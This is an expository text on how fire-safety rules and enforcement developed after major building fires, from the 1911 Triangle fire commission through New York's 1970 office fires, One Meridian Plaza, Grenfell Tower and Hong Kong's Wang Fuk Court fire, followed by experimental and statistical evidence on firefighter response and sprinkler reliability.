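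The commissioners also asked their experts whether to ban manufacturing above a certain story. Gray would have stopped it at the tenth floor, and preferably at the eighth. Gherardi Davis, a former deputy police commissioner, wanted no work with inflammable materials above the eighth or ninth. In the end the Commission let the upper floors stay in use if they had sprinklers. Robert de Forest, who had run the city's tenement department, warned that drastic structural changes could close factories and put people out of work. This was one argument for sprinklers over new stairways or walls.

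The Commission's evidence on sprinklers came from witnesses, who estimated that the systems worked properly in 75 to 95 percent of cases. The modern estimate is about 93 percent. New England textile mills had used sprinklers for many years, and the commissioners heard of only one death in a mill that had them, in a fire just before which someone had shut off the water. But mills were usually lower than lofts and had a single owner, so their impressive record was not evidence of how well sprinklers would work on a loft's ninth floor.

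Porter preferred fire walls. A thick wall from cellar to roof would divide the building into two compartments, and workers on the burning side could walk through a self-closing door to safety without using the stairs. His inspectors found such walls in 35 of the 159 buildings they visited. Porter wanted them in every new factory above seven stories or 85 feet with more than 50 people above the first floor. He thought sprinklers were more useful for protecting property than lives in a fireproof building with protected windows.

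### An alarm system that could not take more alarms

The Commission believed that faster calls to the fire department would have saved lives at the Triangle factory and in the Equitable Building. The Equitable, a large office building on Broadway, burned in January 1912 while the commissioners were preparing their report, and six people died. Water froze on the engines and ladders. A photograph in Croker's book shows an iron column that cracked after losing its protective covering; its metal was only an eighth of an inch thick at one edge. A new 39-story Equitable Building later replaced the old one on the same site.

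The commissioners had intended to require automatic or manual fire alarms in some factories, but they dropped the plan after talking to the fire commissioner and the fire chief. Famous Trials' extract from their *Preliminary Report* gives three reasons. The telegraph system at fire headquarters was "entirely inadequate" for the large number of new alarm stations. Only three or four companies installed such alarms, so a sudden legal requirement might cause serious inconvenience. The fire department also had no control over the private systems, which did not always work.

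The first reason matters most for containment. A fire alarm helps only if somebody can receive the signal and act on it. Cyber responders may face the same limit if automated tools flood them with reports. Sprinklers avoided this problem. The commissioners still believed that factories with more than 250 workers should have a way to alert headquarters, and they planned to return to the subject once conditions had changed.

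The Commission's decision on alarms inside the building is harder to defend. It worried that a bell might cause a panic over a small fire or a false alarm, so it recommended one only where a fire drill needed it. Porter and Beers both wanted alarms inside factories. At the Triangle factory, someone on the eighth floor had telephoned the tenth, but nobody warned the ninth. Nearly everyone on the eighth and tenth floors escaped. The ninth floor also had worse exits, so a bell might not have saved the people there, but this is still better evidence for an alarm than the Commission had against one.

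As a compromise, the Commission recommended a fire drill every three months wherever more than 25 people worked above the ground floor, partly because many employees always used the elevators and did not know where the stairs were. Porter had found attempts at drills in only 18 of his 159 buildings. Before the fire, he had also written to the Triangle company offering to set up drills, and newspapers printed his letter the day after the deaths.

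### What one disaster could not settle

John Kenlon, who had succeeded Croker as fire chief, told the Commission that sprinklers would have saved every life at the Triangle factory. He may have been right, because the fire began in a bin of scraps, where a sprinkler could have stopped it early. But the building also lacked almost every other safeguard. With a warning, an unlocked door and wider stairs, most of the workers on the ninth floor might have escaped even without sprinklers. A single fire in which so much went wrong cannot show which missing safeguard mattered most, or which would save the most lives for the same money in other buildings.

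The fire was also unusual. Witnesses told the New York State Factory Investigating Commission that fires killed about one person a day in New York City. The Triangle fire therefore accounted for roughly 40 percent of a typical year's deaths, and the others died in fires that led to no such commission. The commissioners were charged with examining factories, so they did not study hotels or apartment houses in the same way. They also did not count the factory fires that workers put out with a bucket.

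Porter's inspections are the best corrective to evidence from the fire itself, because they covered buildings that had not burned. His inspectors recorded 105 doors that illegally opened inward, and they judged the fire escapes faulty on 138 of the 152 buildings that had them. These figures show that the Asch Building was not an isolated case, but they do not establish the average condition of New York's factories, because Porter does not explain how he chose the 159 buildings.

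Some of the most persuasive witnesses had a professional or financial interest in fire protection. Croker had left the fire department and opened a fire prevention business, Porter had made his name with factory drills and fire walls, and Gray's company insured factories. Their advice may still have been right, and an insurer loses money if it backs a device that fails. But their agreement on the need for more protection is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no stake in the answer.

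### Sprinklers were older than the tall factories

Practical sprinklers dated from the 1870s and 1880s, but New York was slow to adopt them. According to the Commission, the first lofts went up in about 1887 and were used to store and sell goods before manufacturers moved in. Croker recalled that 20 years earlier the typical factory building had only four or five stories. Tall loft factories were probably common by around 1900, when builders were putting up the Asch Building.

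Only 45 of Porter's 159 buildings (28 percent) had sprinklers in 1911 and 1912. Some of the 159 were low enough for fire ladders to reach, so this figure only roughly indicates the share of tall buildings with sprinklers. If that share was similar, the lag had already lasted more than ten years, and the third date, when most buildings had protection, had not yet arrived.

The mills had adopted sprinklers earlier partly because their insurers rewarded it. The same incentive existed in New York, where the Commission heard that lower premiums would eventually pay for a system. But the owner of a loft building had to install the pipes, while the tenants on each floor owned the goods and probably received much of the saving on insurance. Insurers gave the discount only for a few approved systems, and witnesses suspected the makers of colluding to keep prices high. The workers, who had the most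 to lose, had no say in the purchase.

Porter listed several failed attempts to make fire drills compulsory by law, beginning with a state bill in 1905 that never left committee. After a deadly factory fire in Newark in 1910, a similar bill passed the state assembly but failed in the senate. Even after the Triangle fire, New York's mayor vetoed a bill that would have required drills.

### From recommendations to law

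The Commission was more successful, in part because Wagner was the majority leader of the state senate and Smith was a powerful member of the assembly. The New York State Factory Investigating Commission (1915) lists among its results laws that the legislature passed in 1912 on automatic sprinklers, fire drills, the removal of rubbish and the protection of gas jets. The legislature also required factories to register, which inspectors badly needed because an earlier survey of the cloak and suit trade had found about 30 percent of the shops missing from official records.

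The Commission's timetable gave owners of the most dangerous lofts until 1913 to install sprinklers, or until 1914 with an extension. The list of laws does not show how many complied. Enforcement had been weak before the fire, and the lawyer George Gordon Battle told the Commission that manufacturers treated the courts' small fines as a kind of license fee. In December 1911 a jury acquitted the Triangle company's two owners of manslaughter. Two years after the fire, a court fined one of them, Max Blanck, $20 for locking a door at his new factory during working hours.

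The legislature tried to strengthen enforcement in 1913 by reorganizing the state labor department. By then opposition was growing among employers, who called the new code impractical and costly and warned that it would drive them to other states. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the impeachment of Governor William Sulzer in 1913 weakened the Commission's allies, and legislators friendly to industry then introduced bills to undo much of its work. Some would have narrowed the legal definition of a factory, and others would have returned enforcement to local authorities, which could have restored some of the confusion Croker had described.

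Many of these bills passed in 1915, four years after the fire, but the governor vetoed all but one. In 1919 the state created an industrial commission that could set safety rules without waiting for the legislature to pass a new law for each danger. One of its members was Frances Perkins, who had taken the Triangle commissioners on tours of factories and later became U.S. Secretary of Labor.

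## Inquiries into later tower fires, from New York in 1970 to Hong Kong in 2025

Designers of later towers expected fire-resisting floors and walls to keep a fire where it began until firefighters could reach it and put it out. In New York, Philadelphia, London and Hong Kong, fires spread past those barriers, and inquiries investigated why.

In some fires, no rule required the protection that would have helped. In others, a rule had existed for years, but nobody had made the owner or contractor follow it. A legislature can pass a missing rule fairly quickly, but a new rule does little where people already ignore the old ones.

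### New York's office fires of 1970

New York's skyscrapers of the 1930s had heavy steel-and-concrete frames and fairly small offices. In the late 1960s, new materials and a new building code allowed lighter towers with glass-and-metal walls and huge open floors. According to City Limits, a New York news site, developers were sure that these buildings could withstand fire. John O'Hagan, the city's top fire chief, had been warning for years that the new towers were dangerous.

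The size of the open floors was itself a problem. Vincent Dunn, a retired New York fire chief, told City Limits that a floor of the World Trade Center covered 40,000 square feet, while one hose stream could put out a fire of only about 2,500. By those figures, a fire across a whole floor would have needed 16 streams. That is probably far more than crews could have run from the stairways, so they could have reached the floor and still been unable to save it.

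In August 1970 a fire started on the 33rd floor of One New York Plaza, a 50-story office tower in Lower Manhattan, and killed two people. In December a fire at 919 Third Avenue killed three. Elevators carried victims to the burning floors. Some elevators of the time had call buttons that reacted to heat, so a fire could call an elevator to its floor. Smoke could then hold the doors open by blocking the light beam that controlled them.

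Each floor was supposed to contain a fire, but at One New York Plaza the fire spread between floors, partly through gaps where the floors met the outer wall. The air-conditioning ducts in such towers could also carry smoke from one floor to another. None of this necessarily broke the law, since the city had approved a new kind of building without requiring fire protection suited to it.

### Local Law 5 and its compliance dates

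The city council responded with Local Law 5, which took effect in January 1973, less than two and a half years after the first fire. It applied to office buildings at least 100 feet tall, including existing ones. (City Limits gives the threshold as 100 stories, which must be a mistake, because only the Empire State Building and the two World Trade Center towers would have qualified.) The law called for elevators that returned to the ground floor in a fire, alarms with loudspeakers, and staff trained to direct people. Owners also had the choice of either dividing large floors into compartments and blowing clean air into the stairs, or installing sprinklers.

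Real-estate interests challenged the law, but New York's courts upheld it in *McCallin v. Walsh* (1978), when it was five years old. The ruling confirmed that a city could impose new safety duties on buildings that had been legal when they were built. In 1979 the council revised the compliance dates (Razza and Grill, *Amendments to the Fire Protection and Life Safety Provisions*, 2005). The final date became February 1988, more than 17 years after the fires.

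Meanwhile, the council kept adding to the law. Razza and Grill list measures on the inspection of sprayed-on fireproofing in 1976, on fire wardens in 1978 and on stair pressurization in 1979. A broader law in 1984 required sprinklers in new high-rise offices. Older offices could still do without them if their owners had chosen compartments and pressurized stairs.

That choice lasted until after the attacks of September 11, 2001. New York had usually chosen to "defend in place", evacuating only the burning floor and the floors next to it. Federal investigators estimated that about 14,000 people might have died if the World Trade Center had been full, because the stairs lacked the capacity to evacuate everyone in time. Local Law 26 of 2004 required sprinklers in most office buildings over 100 feet tall, including those that earlier laws had exempted, and gave owners 15 years to comply.

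The vast majority of covered buildings missed the 2019 deadline, and one in five still did not comply in late 2024. The Real Estate Board of New York, which represents developers, told City Limits that some offices had been continuously occupied since 2004, which made the work very hard to finish. It also said many of the late buildings were close to compliance. Even so, some New York offices still lacked working sprinklers more than half a century after the fires of 1970, although sprinklers were already a mature technology in 1970.

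Apartment buildings had separate, weaker rules. In 2022 a fire in a 19-story tower at Twin Parks in the Bronx killed 17 people. The rules did not require the tower to have sprinklers, and its alarm did not notify the fire department. Self-closing doors failed to close, and smoke spread through the building. Within months the council tightened the rules on self-closing doors and space heaters. Some safety experts were disappointed that it did not address sprinklers or the alarm connection.

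Enforcement may also have weakened. The fire department wrote more than 7,000 code violations in fiscal year 2019 and 2,017 in fiscal 2024. Joann Ariola, who chaired the council's fire committee, thought the city needed more inspectors, though the drop could also mean that owners had become more careful.

### One Meridian Plaza, Philadelphia, 1991

The 38-story One Meridian Plaza had almost no sprinklers above ground when it opened in the early 1970s, and Philadelphia's code did not require them. In 1984 the city began to require sprinklers in new high-rises, but not in existing ones. The owners were adding sprinklers floor by floor as leases ended and expected to finish in 1993. By February 1991 they had completed four of the upper floors, including the 30th.

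The U.S. Fire Administration's report on the fire traces it to rags soaked in linseed oil, which workers had left on the 22nd floor after refinishing woodwork. The oil gives off heat as it dries, and a pile of rags can trap enough heat to ignite. When the alarm sounded on a Saturday evening, an employee took the elevator up to investigate, and the doors opened on the fire. He survived because a guard brought the car back down. Despite the alarm, the first call to the fire department came from a passerby in the street.

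In a tall building, the pressure near the bottom of a standpipe can be too high for a hose, so engineers fit valves that reduce it. The valves at Meridian Plaza were set wrong and delivered less than 60 psi, but the Philadelphia firefighters' nozzles were designed for 100. Adjusting the valves took special tools and a technician who knew how to use them. By the time a technician had corrected the pressure, the fire had been spreading for hours.

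The power failure had stopped the elevators and left the stairs dark. The three firefighters who died had gone up to ventilate a stairway and become disoriented in the smoke on the 28th floor. Commanders eventually withdrew everyone because a structural engineer warned that the damaged floors might collapse. More than 300 firefighters had responded.

The fire had burned out eight floors when it reached the 30th, where sprinklers put out the flames wherever they entered. The Fire Administration credits the sprinklers alone with stopping the fire from climbing further. The building had lost power, so crews who could no longer fight the fire themselves were using fire engines in the street to pump water to the sprinklers.

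Few disasters provide such a direct comparison, because floors with and without sprinklers faced the same fire in the same building. The comparison has limits, since the sprinklers on the 30th floor met the flames at the edges and did not have to control a floor already burning from wall to wall. The position of the protected floors was also lucky, because a fire that began on the 36th floor could have burned to the roof without reaching a sprinkler.

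Before the end of 1991, Philadelphia's city council passed an ordinance that required sprinklers in existing nonresidential high-rises by 1997. The ordinance gave owners much less time than New York's law had, and it did not let them build compartments instead. One Meridian Plaza never reopened, and its owners had it torn down in 1999.

### Grenfell Tower, London, 2017

In most English apartment blocks each flat is its own fire compartment, so the fire service normally tells everyone outside the burning flat to stay put. The advice keeps people out of smoky corridors and leaves the stairs free for firefighters. It also allowed architects to give a tall block a single narrow staircase, because they did not expect all the residents to leave at once.

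Grenfell Tower was a 24-story block of this kind in west London, with one staircase and no sprinklers in its flats. A renovation completed in 2016 covered its concrete walls with insulation and decorative panels. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that melts and burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminum. As a result, fire could spread from one compartment to another along the outside of the building.

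Shortly before 1 a.m. on June 14, 2017, a fire began near a refrigerator in a fourth-floor kitchen at Grenfell Tower in London. By about 1:09 it had escaped past the window into the cladding. Firefighters first entered the kitchen at 1:14 and dealt with an ordinary appliance fire, but the flames outside were already climbing and reached the roof by 1:27. The fire killed 72 people. The London Fire Brigade's tallest ladders at the time extended to 32 meters (105 feet), less than half the height of the tower.

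Emergency operators kept telling callers to stay in their flats until 2:47. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, concluded in its first report, in 2019, that commanders should have ordered an evacuation between 1:30 and 1:50, and that doing so would probably have saved lives. It blamed the fire brigade as an institution more than the officers at the scene. The brigade had not trained its commanders to recognize when a tower needed to be evacuated or to organize an evacuation, and staying put had become an "article of faith".

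This finding relies partly on hindsight. An evacuation would have sent people down a single staircase that was filling with smoke and in use by fire crews, and the building had no alarm to tell every resident to leave. But many residents did get down the stairs, where conditions worsened through the night. The commanders' lack of a plan for a failed compartment is harder to excuse, because the brigade knew about cladding fires abroad.

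The inquiry's second report, in 2024, examined how the regulatory system had dealt with the panels. Panels with this type of core had burned violently in a government-commissioned test in 2001, but officials kept the result confidential and did not tighten the guidance. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, killed six people, and in 2013 a coroner asked ministers to review the official guidance on fire safety. They had not completed that review when Grenfell burned. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled buyers about their products, and that the local council's building inspectors had failed to check the renovation properly.

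England's Building Regulations required the outer walls of a building to "adequately resist the spread of fire", and Moore-Bick found that Grenfell's did not. The problem was the guidance builders used, which defined acceptable materials by an old surface test that a panel could pass despite its plastic core. A designer who misread the guidance, an inspector who did not look closely and a manufacturer who hid bad test results could all contribute to the same illegal wall.

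### England's new rules and the second staircase

The first change came after 18 months, in December 2018, when the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings above 18 meters. In 2020 it lowered the height above which new blocks of flats should have sprinklers from 30 meters to 11. The Building Safety Act followed in 2022, and from January 2023 owners of high-rise blocks had to give fire services floor plans and details of the outer walls.

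The rule requiring a second staircase took much longer. Moore-Bick's first report did not recommend one. The government first proposed the rule in late 2022, for new residential buildings above 30 meters, and lowered the threshold to 18 meters in July 2023 after fire chiefs and architects argued for a lower threshold. The revised guidance took effect on September 30, 2026, more than nine years after the fire. Projects already in the approval system by that date can keep a single staircase if construction is far enough along by March 2028.

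A second staircase gives residents a way out if smoke fills the first, and lets crews go up one while people come down the other. It is a built-in protection in case another, the compartment, fails. Adding a staircase to an existing tower is usually impractical, so the more relevant change for people living in one is a regulation, in force since April 2026, that gives residents who would struggle to get out unaided the right to an individual evacuation plan.

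Removing dangerous cladding has been slow. As with New York's offices, fixing existing buildings was harder than changing the rules for new ones. In mid-2025 the government knew of roughly 5,000 residential buildings over 11 meters with unsafe cladding, and contractors had finished work on only about a third. Owners, builders, leaseholders and ministers argued for years over who should pay.

### Wang Fuk Court, Hong Kong, 2025

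Wang Fuk Court was an estate of eight residential towers in Hong Kong's Tai Po district. In November 2025, all eight were covered in bamboo scaffolding and netting for a facade renovation that cost HK$336 million (about US$43 million). On November 26, a fire spread to seven of them. It killed 168 people and left some 5,000 homeless, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong leader John Lee apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026).

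Hong Kong's government appointed an independent committee led by a judge, David Lok. The committee held 30 hearings with 80 witnesses and produced a report of more than 1,000 pages, which the government published on October 29, 2026. It concluded that a cigarette most likely started the fire. The fire began on a flat roof at first-floor level, and residents had complained for months about rubbish that workers dropped there from the scaffolding.

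*It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026) reconstructs the first half hour from the report. A security camera recorded faint smoke at 2:33 p.m., and a resident called the fire service at 2:50. At about 2:58 the netting caught fire. It was a paler green and slightly cheaper than the netting elsewhere on the site, and it contained no fire retardant. Flames reached the top of the tower in less than a minute.

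The fire started well within reach of a ladder or hose, as the one at Grenfell had. Firefighters had eight minutes between the call and when the fire ran up the building. A crew that arrived in five minutes would have had three to find the flat roof and get water onto it. The best chance to stop the fire was probably in the 17 minutes between the first visible smoke and the call.

Apps contrasts the flames' peak speed of ten meters per second with eight meters per minute at Grenfell. That would make them 75 times as fast, but the comparison may be between a brief maximum and a more sustained rate. A 31-story tower is roughly 85 meters tall, so flames that climbed it in less than a minute averaged at least 85 meters per minute, more than ten times the Grenfell figure, and no fire service could keep up with a fire spreading at either speed.

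The renovation had also opened the escape routes to smoke. Workers had replaced some staircase windows with wooden boards or movable panels so they could step between the stairs and the scaffolding. Smoke came in through these openings, and residents reported that the stairs were black with it by 2:58. Foam boards over the apartment windows helped the fire spread and kept people from seeing it. The fire alarm had been shut down. ABC News' *Hong Kong's housing minister resigns after fire investigation finds inadequate oversight* (2026) reports the committee's finding that most of the victims died from smoke rather than burns.

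A lawyer for the government told the committee that firefighters met temperatures of about 800°C (1,470°F) in some apartments and 400°C in some exit corridors (China Daily, 2026). When they arrived, commanders did not know which of the estate's fire systems were out of service. Firefighters also testified that they had no official guidelines for evacuating people when the alarms fail, Shi (2026) reports in *Fire commanders admit to evacuation gaps with inactive alarms*. London's commanders had lacked the same kind of plan eight years earlier.

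### Who was responsible for the complaints

Residents had complained about the work for more than a year. The Labour Department inspected the site 16 times between July 2024 and the fire, the last time six days before it, and sent the contractor written reminders about fire precautions. The committee found that "no government department took effective ownership" of the fire hazards and that the complaints "fell into a vacuum". Edward Croker said nearly the same about New York's departments after the Triangle fire.

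The committee mainly blamed the contractor, Prestige Construction & Engineering, and the project's consultant, Will Power Architects. It also found that registered professionals had lent their names to official forms for a fee without doing any real work. But it did not accept deception as an excuse for the regulators. In its view, the deception had worked because "the regulators' own practices enabled it", as they relied on the good faith of the companies they were supposed to check. The committee singled out the Buildings Department and the Housing Bureau's Independent Checking Unit, which had the primary duty to supervise the work.

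Not everyone agreed on what had failed. *Committee hears legal gray areas, expertise gaps blocked Tai Po fire fixes* (Lu, 2026) reports that the head of the owners' corporation told the committee it could not make the contractor fix the hazards because it lacked engineering expertise and some construction standards were ambiguous. He had an obvious reason to say so, but two professors at Hong Kong Polytechnic University also saw a gap in the rules. *Wang Fuk Court fire result of ‘systemic failure’ in policy* (Wong, 2026) reports their testimony that local building regulations deal largely with fires that start indoors.

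Some of the evidence remains incomplete. The committee lacked the statutory powers of a full public inquiry, whereas the commissioners of 1911 could compel witnesses to testify. The Hong Kong government defended the arrangement partly because it was faster, as the public wanted answers soon and some large renovations were on hold until the committee finished. The published report has redactions to protect the criminal trials. Hong Kong's Information Services Department's *政府公開大埔火災獨立委員會報告* (2026) says the full text will be published after the trials. Prestige, Will Power and seven people face at least 25 charges, including manslaughter.

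### Hong Kong's response

About a week after the fire, officials ordered contractors to take down the netting on some 200 other buildings. This was one of the fastest protective measures in the four cases, and it was possible because netting is temporary and can be removed much faster than cladding.

The larger reforms came with the report, 11 months after the fire. John Lee, Hong Kong's chief executive, apologized and announced the resignation of the housing secretary, Winnie Ho. He said she bore political responsibility, although the committee had found no personal wrongdoing. A separate team has three months to determine whether staff in the four agencies neglected their duties.

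Most of the measures concern supervision. *成立督導委員會 落實改革建議* (2026), from Hong Kong's Information Services Department, describes a shared database in which departments will pool their records of inspections, violations and convictions. It will also include complaints about building maintenance, and the government plans to use AI to track how departments handle them and to identify sites that draw repeated complaints. A database can show that five people have reported the same foam boards to three departments, but someone still has to order the boards removed.

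The government is also setting up a Building Maintenance Support and Services Bureau to help owners choose inspectors and contractors. It has set aside HK$300 million, two-thirds of it to reduce the fees owners pay, and wants the service to begin in January 2027. The bureau addresses owners' lack of expertise more directly than a new safety standard would.

Another proposal would make it a crime for companies to rig bids for major building maintenance, with up to ten years in prison. The committee had described a "corrupt eco-system" of bid-rigging in the industry, with some links to organized crime. Bid-rigging can leave owners with a contractor they would not otherwise have chosen. The government still has to submit this bill to the legislature.

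By November 23, 2026, Lee was pressing departments to speed up the reforms, according to Xinhua's *HKSAR gov't to push ahead with reforms* (2026). A new Public Housing Building Control Section has replaced the Independent Checking Unit. It is too early to tell whether the new section will supervise sites differently or whether the change is mainly in name.

### Missing rules and rules nobody enforced

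| Fire | Protection that no rule required | Rule or standard that people did not follow | Time to the main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1970 | Elevator recall; sprinklers, or compartments with pressurized stairs, in tall offices | Little clear evidence | Under 2½ years to a law, over 17 to its last compliance date |
| One Meridian Plaza, 1991 | Sprinklers in existing offices | Adequate pressure at the standpipe outlets | Under 1 year to an ordinance, about 6 to its deadline |
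| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | A second staircase; sprinklers in existing flats | Outer walls that resist the spread of fire | 18 months to a cladding ban, over 9 years to a second-staircase rule |
| Wang Fuk Court, 2025 | Evacuation guidelines for when alarms fail; possibly clear standards for temporary coverings | Smoke-free stairs; genuine checks by registered professionals | 11 months to a reform program, with some laws still pending |

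The New York fires best fit the idea of capability outrunning regulation. Builders had adopted a new design that the code did not yet adequately cover, and Local Law 5 filled much of that gap on paper. In the three later fires, important protections were already compulsory or at least standard practice. By 1991 every fire department with tall buildings knew that a standpipe had to deliver enough pressure, and English law regulated outer walls long before Grenfell was renovated.

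The netting at Wang Fuk Court is harder to classify. Official guidance in Hong Kong called for fire-retardant netting, but the Labour Department had told a resident before the fire that the laws it enforced did not cover the matter. If that was correct, an inspector who saw the hazard would have had no clear power to act on it. The committee still faulted the regulators for not properly investigating the netting or the foam boards. Even a department that thinks its powers are too weak can test a sample and warn residents.

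Renovation creates its own fire risks. Three of the four buildings were being renovated or had recently been renovated when they burned. Workers had left oily rags at Meridian Plaza, contractors had covered Grenfell with cladding that contained plastic, and Wang Fuk Court was under renovation while thousands of people lived there. Building codes mostly cover finished buildings. An inspector who approved the original stairs at Wang Fuk Court could not have known about the openings that workers cut into them decades later.

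Unenforced rules are also harder to detect before a disaster, because the records look correct. The forms for Wang Fuk Court had the required signatures. Somebody had to visit the site, without relying on the people who had signed, to discover that the signatures were not evidence of compliance. Compliance with New York's sprinkler law is easier to check, because the city can count the buildings that have not complied and publish the number.

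### The fires without an inquiry

All four investigations followed disasters. A kitchen fire that a closed door stops from spreading does not get a judge-led inquiry. Hong Kong has about ten thousand fires a year, by Apps' figure, and the committee examined one of them.

The lack of evidence about contained fires matters most for the advice to stay put. English crews attend several hundred fires a year in blocks of ten or more floors. Most of these fires never leave the flat where they began, and the neighbors are safer indoors than on the stairs. The Grenfell fire showed that the advice can be fatal when the outer wall burns, but it could not show how many people would be hurt if every tower were evacuated at every alarm. Fire services therefore still tell most residents to stay put, while planning for fires in which they must change that advice.

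## Experiments and statistics on fires above ladder height

Ladders don't reach the upper floors of American high-rises, yet a reported fire in a high-rise apartment building is less likely to kill someone than a reported fire in a house. So, on average, built-in protection seems to make up for the ladders' limited reach. The evidence comes from timed experiments and counts of ordinary fires, and both provide the least evidence about the rare fires in which several protections fail together.

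### Forty-eight timed runs in an empty office building

Between May and July 2012, Averill and colleagues, in a study led by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), timed firefighters from 13 departments in the vacant Virginia building. They set an imaginary fire on the tenth floor, an open space of 30,000 square feet with 96 plywood cubicles. They placed one victim there and another on the floor above. Each engine and ladder truck carried three, four, five or six firefighters, the first wave of vehicles was small or large, and the firefighters went up by stairs or elevator. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations three times.

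The researchers modeled the fire on a computer and used artificial smoke. Firefighters dragged hoses full of sand, which weighed about as much as hoses full of water, and pressed buttons along the walls so that the researchers could follow their search.

| Crew size | Water on the fire, using stairs | Water on the fire, using elevator | Victim's gas dose, stairs | Victim's gas dose, elevator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
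| 3 | 18:48 | 15:45 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 17:01 | 14:47 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 15:19 | 14:21 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 14:52 | 12:10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The times are in minutes and seconds after ignition. The dose is the amount of toxic gas that the victim on the tenth floor would have breathed before rescue. It assumes a fire that grows at a medium rate in a building without sprinklers. At a dose of 1, about half of people can no longer escape on their own. At 0.3, about 11 percent cannot, mostly the very young, the old and the sick.

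Crew size mattered most in the search. Three-person crews found the victim on the tenth floor about 50 minutes after ignition and six-person crews after about 21 minutes, even though 9 to 11 firefighters searched in every case. The three-person crews were slower because they had to stay together and needed relief more often, while larger crews could split up and search two routes at once.

Using elevators shortened the whole operation by three to five minutes. Adding one person to each crew helped more than sending more vehicles in the first wave.

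One of the lead researchers worked for the International Association of Fire Fighters (IAFF), a union with an interest in larger crews. Stopwatch times leave little room for bias, but every run used the same number of vehicles, so the six-person crews totaled 120 firefighters and the three-person crews only 66. The experiment therefore cannot show whether 120 people in crews of three would have done just as well.

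### One fire with and without a sprinkler

Averill and colleagues also modeled the same fires with sprinklers, so the response times of a crew and a sprinkler can be compared. They assumed that somebody would notice the fire and call within 30 seconds, that the dispatcher would need another minute, and that the crew would need 80 seconds to leave the station.

| Time after ignition | What happens in a medium-growth fire |
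|---|---|
| 0:30 | Somebody has noticed the fire and called |
| 1:30 | The dispatcher has alerted the crews |
| 2:45 | A sprinkler opens, if there is one |
| 2:50 | The first engine leaves its station |
| 6:04 | The engine stops at the building |
| 7:34 | The first crew has its equipment and starts work |
| 12:10 | Six-person crews using the elevator have water on the fire |
| 18:48 | Three-person crews using the stairs have water on the fire |

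A medium fire reaches one megawatt after five minutes, NIST (2013) explains in its summary of the experiments. That is roughly the heat from an upholstered chair burning at its peak. The fire grows with the square of time:

heat output in megawatts = (minutes since ignition ÷ 5)²

After 2 minutes and 45 seconds, the formula gives 0.3 megawatts for one cubicle. The simulated fire was about twice that size, 0.64 megawatts, probably because two cubicles were already burning. By then the air at the ceiling had reached 74°C (165°F), and the sprinkler opened. Without a sprinkler, each cubicle would reach its peak of about 2.5 megawatts after eight minutes and set fire to its neighbors. Three-person crews using the stairs would face a fire of about 11 megawatts, or five burning cubicles, while six-person crews using the elevator would face two burning cubicles.

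In the model, a sprinkler stops the fire from growing until a crew arrives but does not put it out. A fire that burns at 0.64 megawatts for the 16 minutes until the slowest crews have water on it releases about 0.65 gigajoules, including the growth before the sprinkler opened. Without a sprinkler, it would have released 7.1 gigajoules, about 11 times as much. The sprinkler lowers the victim's dose from 1.22 to 0.17, about as much as doubling every crew and giving them all an elevator would. The largest crews, with an elevator but no sprinkler, kept the dose to 0.14.

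Height explains only part of the crews' delay. The first crew started work at street level almost five minutes after the sprinkler opened, so the sprinkler would have acted first even if the fire had been on the ground floor or a ladder could have reached the tenth. Three-person crews that used the elevator got water on the fire only about three minutes sooner.

The sprinkler results come entirely from a model in which the sprinkler works. The crews' results are optimistic too, because they worked by daylight in an empty building. With 200 people on each floor, a full evacuation by the stairs would take more than 29 minutes, and firefighters could meet people coming down for up to 22 of those minutes. The dose calculation leaves out cyanide and heat, and the model keeps the fire on one floor. Most of these simplifications make the building without sprinklers look safer than it would be, so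 the advantage of a working sprinkler is probably larger than calculated.

### Death rates in tall and low buildings

From 2014 to 2018, 3.4 people died for every 1,000 reported fires in American high-rise apartment buildings, according to *NFPA Journal* (2021), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association. In 2018 the rate was 4.2 for all apartments and 7.5 for all homes. Messerschmidt, in *Fire Safety in the US since 1980*, puts the number of high-rise apartment fires at about 8,600 a year, which implies about 29 deaths a year at the 2014 to 2018 rate. NFPA's *High-Rise Building Fires in the United States, 2019-2023* (2025) updates the data on causes, areas of origin and property damage to 2023.

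A death rate per fire depends heavily on how many small fires are counted. Suppose two buildings each have one fire death in ten years. If residents of the first report 200 fires and alarms in the second automatically report 400, the second has half the death rate, although its residents are no safer. Tall buildings are more likely than houses to have such alarms. The rate for all homes was higher in 2018 than in 1980, but the rate can rise without homes becoming more dangerous if the number of minor fires falls faster than the number of deaths.

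Trends over time have a similar problem. In an older report on high-rise fires from 2005 to 2009, the NFPA also found a lower risk in tall buildings, but it warned that a change in how fire departments report incidents explains much of the apparent fall in high-rise fires after 1998.

Death rates per resident don't depend on which fires people report. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) calculates these rates for 2023 from every publicly reported death in a home fire. Apartment buildings from 2000 or later had 1.2 deaths per million residents, compared with 7.7 in older apartment buildings and 7.6 in single-family houses. Apartments were therefore safer than houses only in the newer buildings. *Fire Safety By Building Type and Single Stair* (Rodnyansky, 2025) found the same difference by age in both small and large apartment buildings.

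### How often sprinklers open and hold a fire

*US Experience with Sprinklers* (Ahrens, 2022) reports that sprinklers were present in about 10 percent of reported structure fires from 2015 to 2019, and that in 95 percent of those the fire stayed in the room where it began. Sprinklers are much more common in tall buildings, but in 2011 an estimated half of high-rise hotels and apartment buildings had none, as did about a quarter of high-rise hospitals and similar buildings. Those shares have probably fallen since, because new towers must have sprinklers and some cities have required older ones to add them.

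To succeed, a sprinkler must open and then control the fire. If sprinklers open in 93 percent of fires and control 96 percent of those, they succeed in 89 percent. An older count in NFPA Journal (2012), which covers only fires large enough to set off a sprinkler in the area where they burned, puts the success rate at 88 percent. Wet systems, which keep water in the pipes, succeeded 89 percent of the time. Dry systems, which hold air in the pipes until a sprinkler opens and suit places where water would freeze, succeeded 76 percent of the time.

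Most sprinkler failures happen because somebody shut off the system before the fire. This was the cause in 65 percent of failures in the NFPA figures that Averill and colleagues cite. In another 16 percent, somebody interfered, for example by turning off the water too early. Poor maintenance accounted for 11 percent and the wrong type of system for 5 percent. Damaged parts caused only 3 percent of failures, which means they stopped sprinklers in about one fire in 500.

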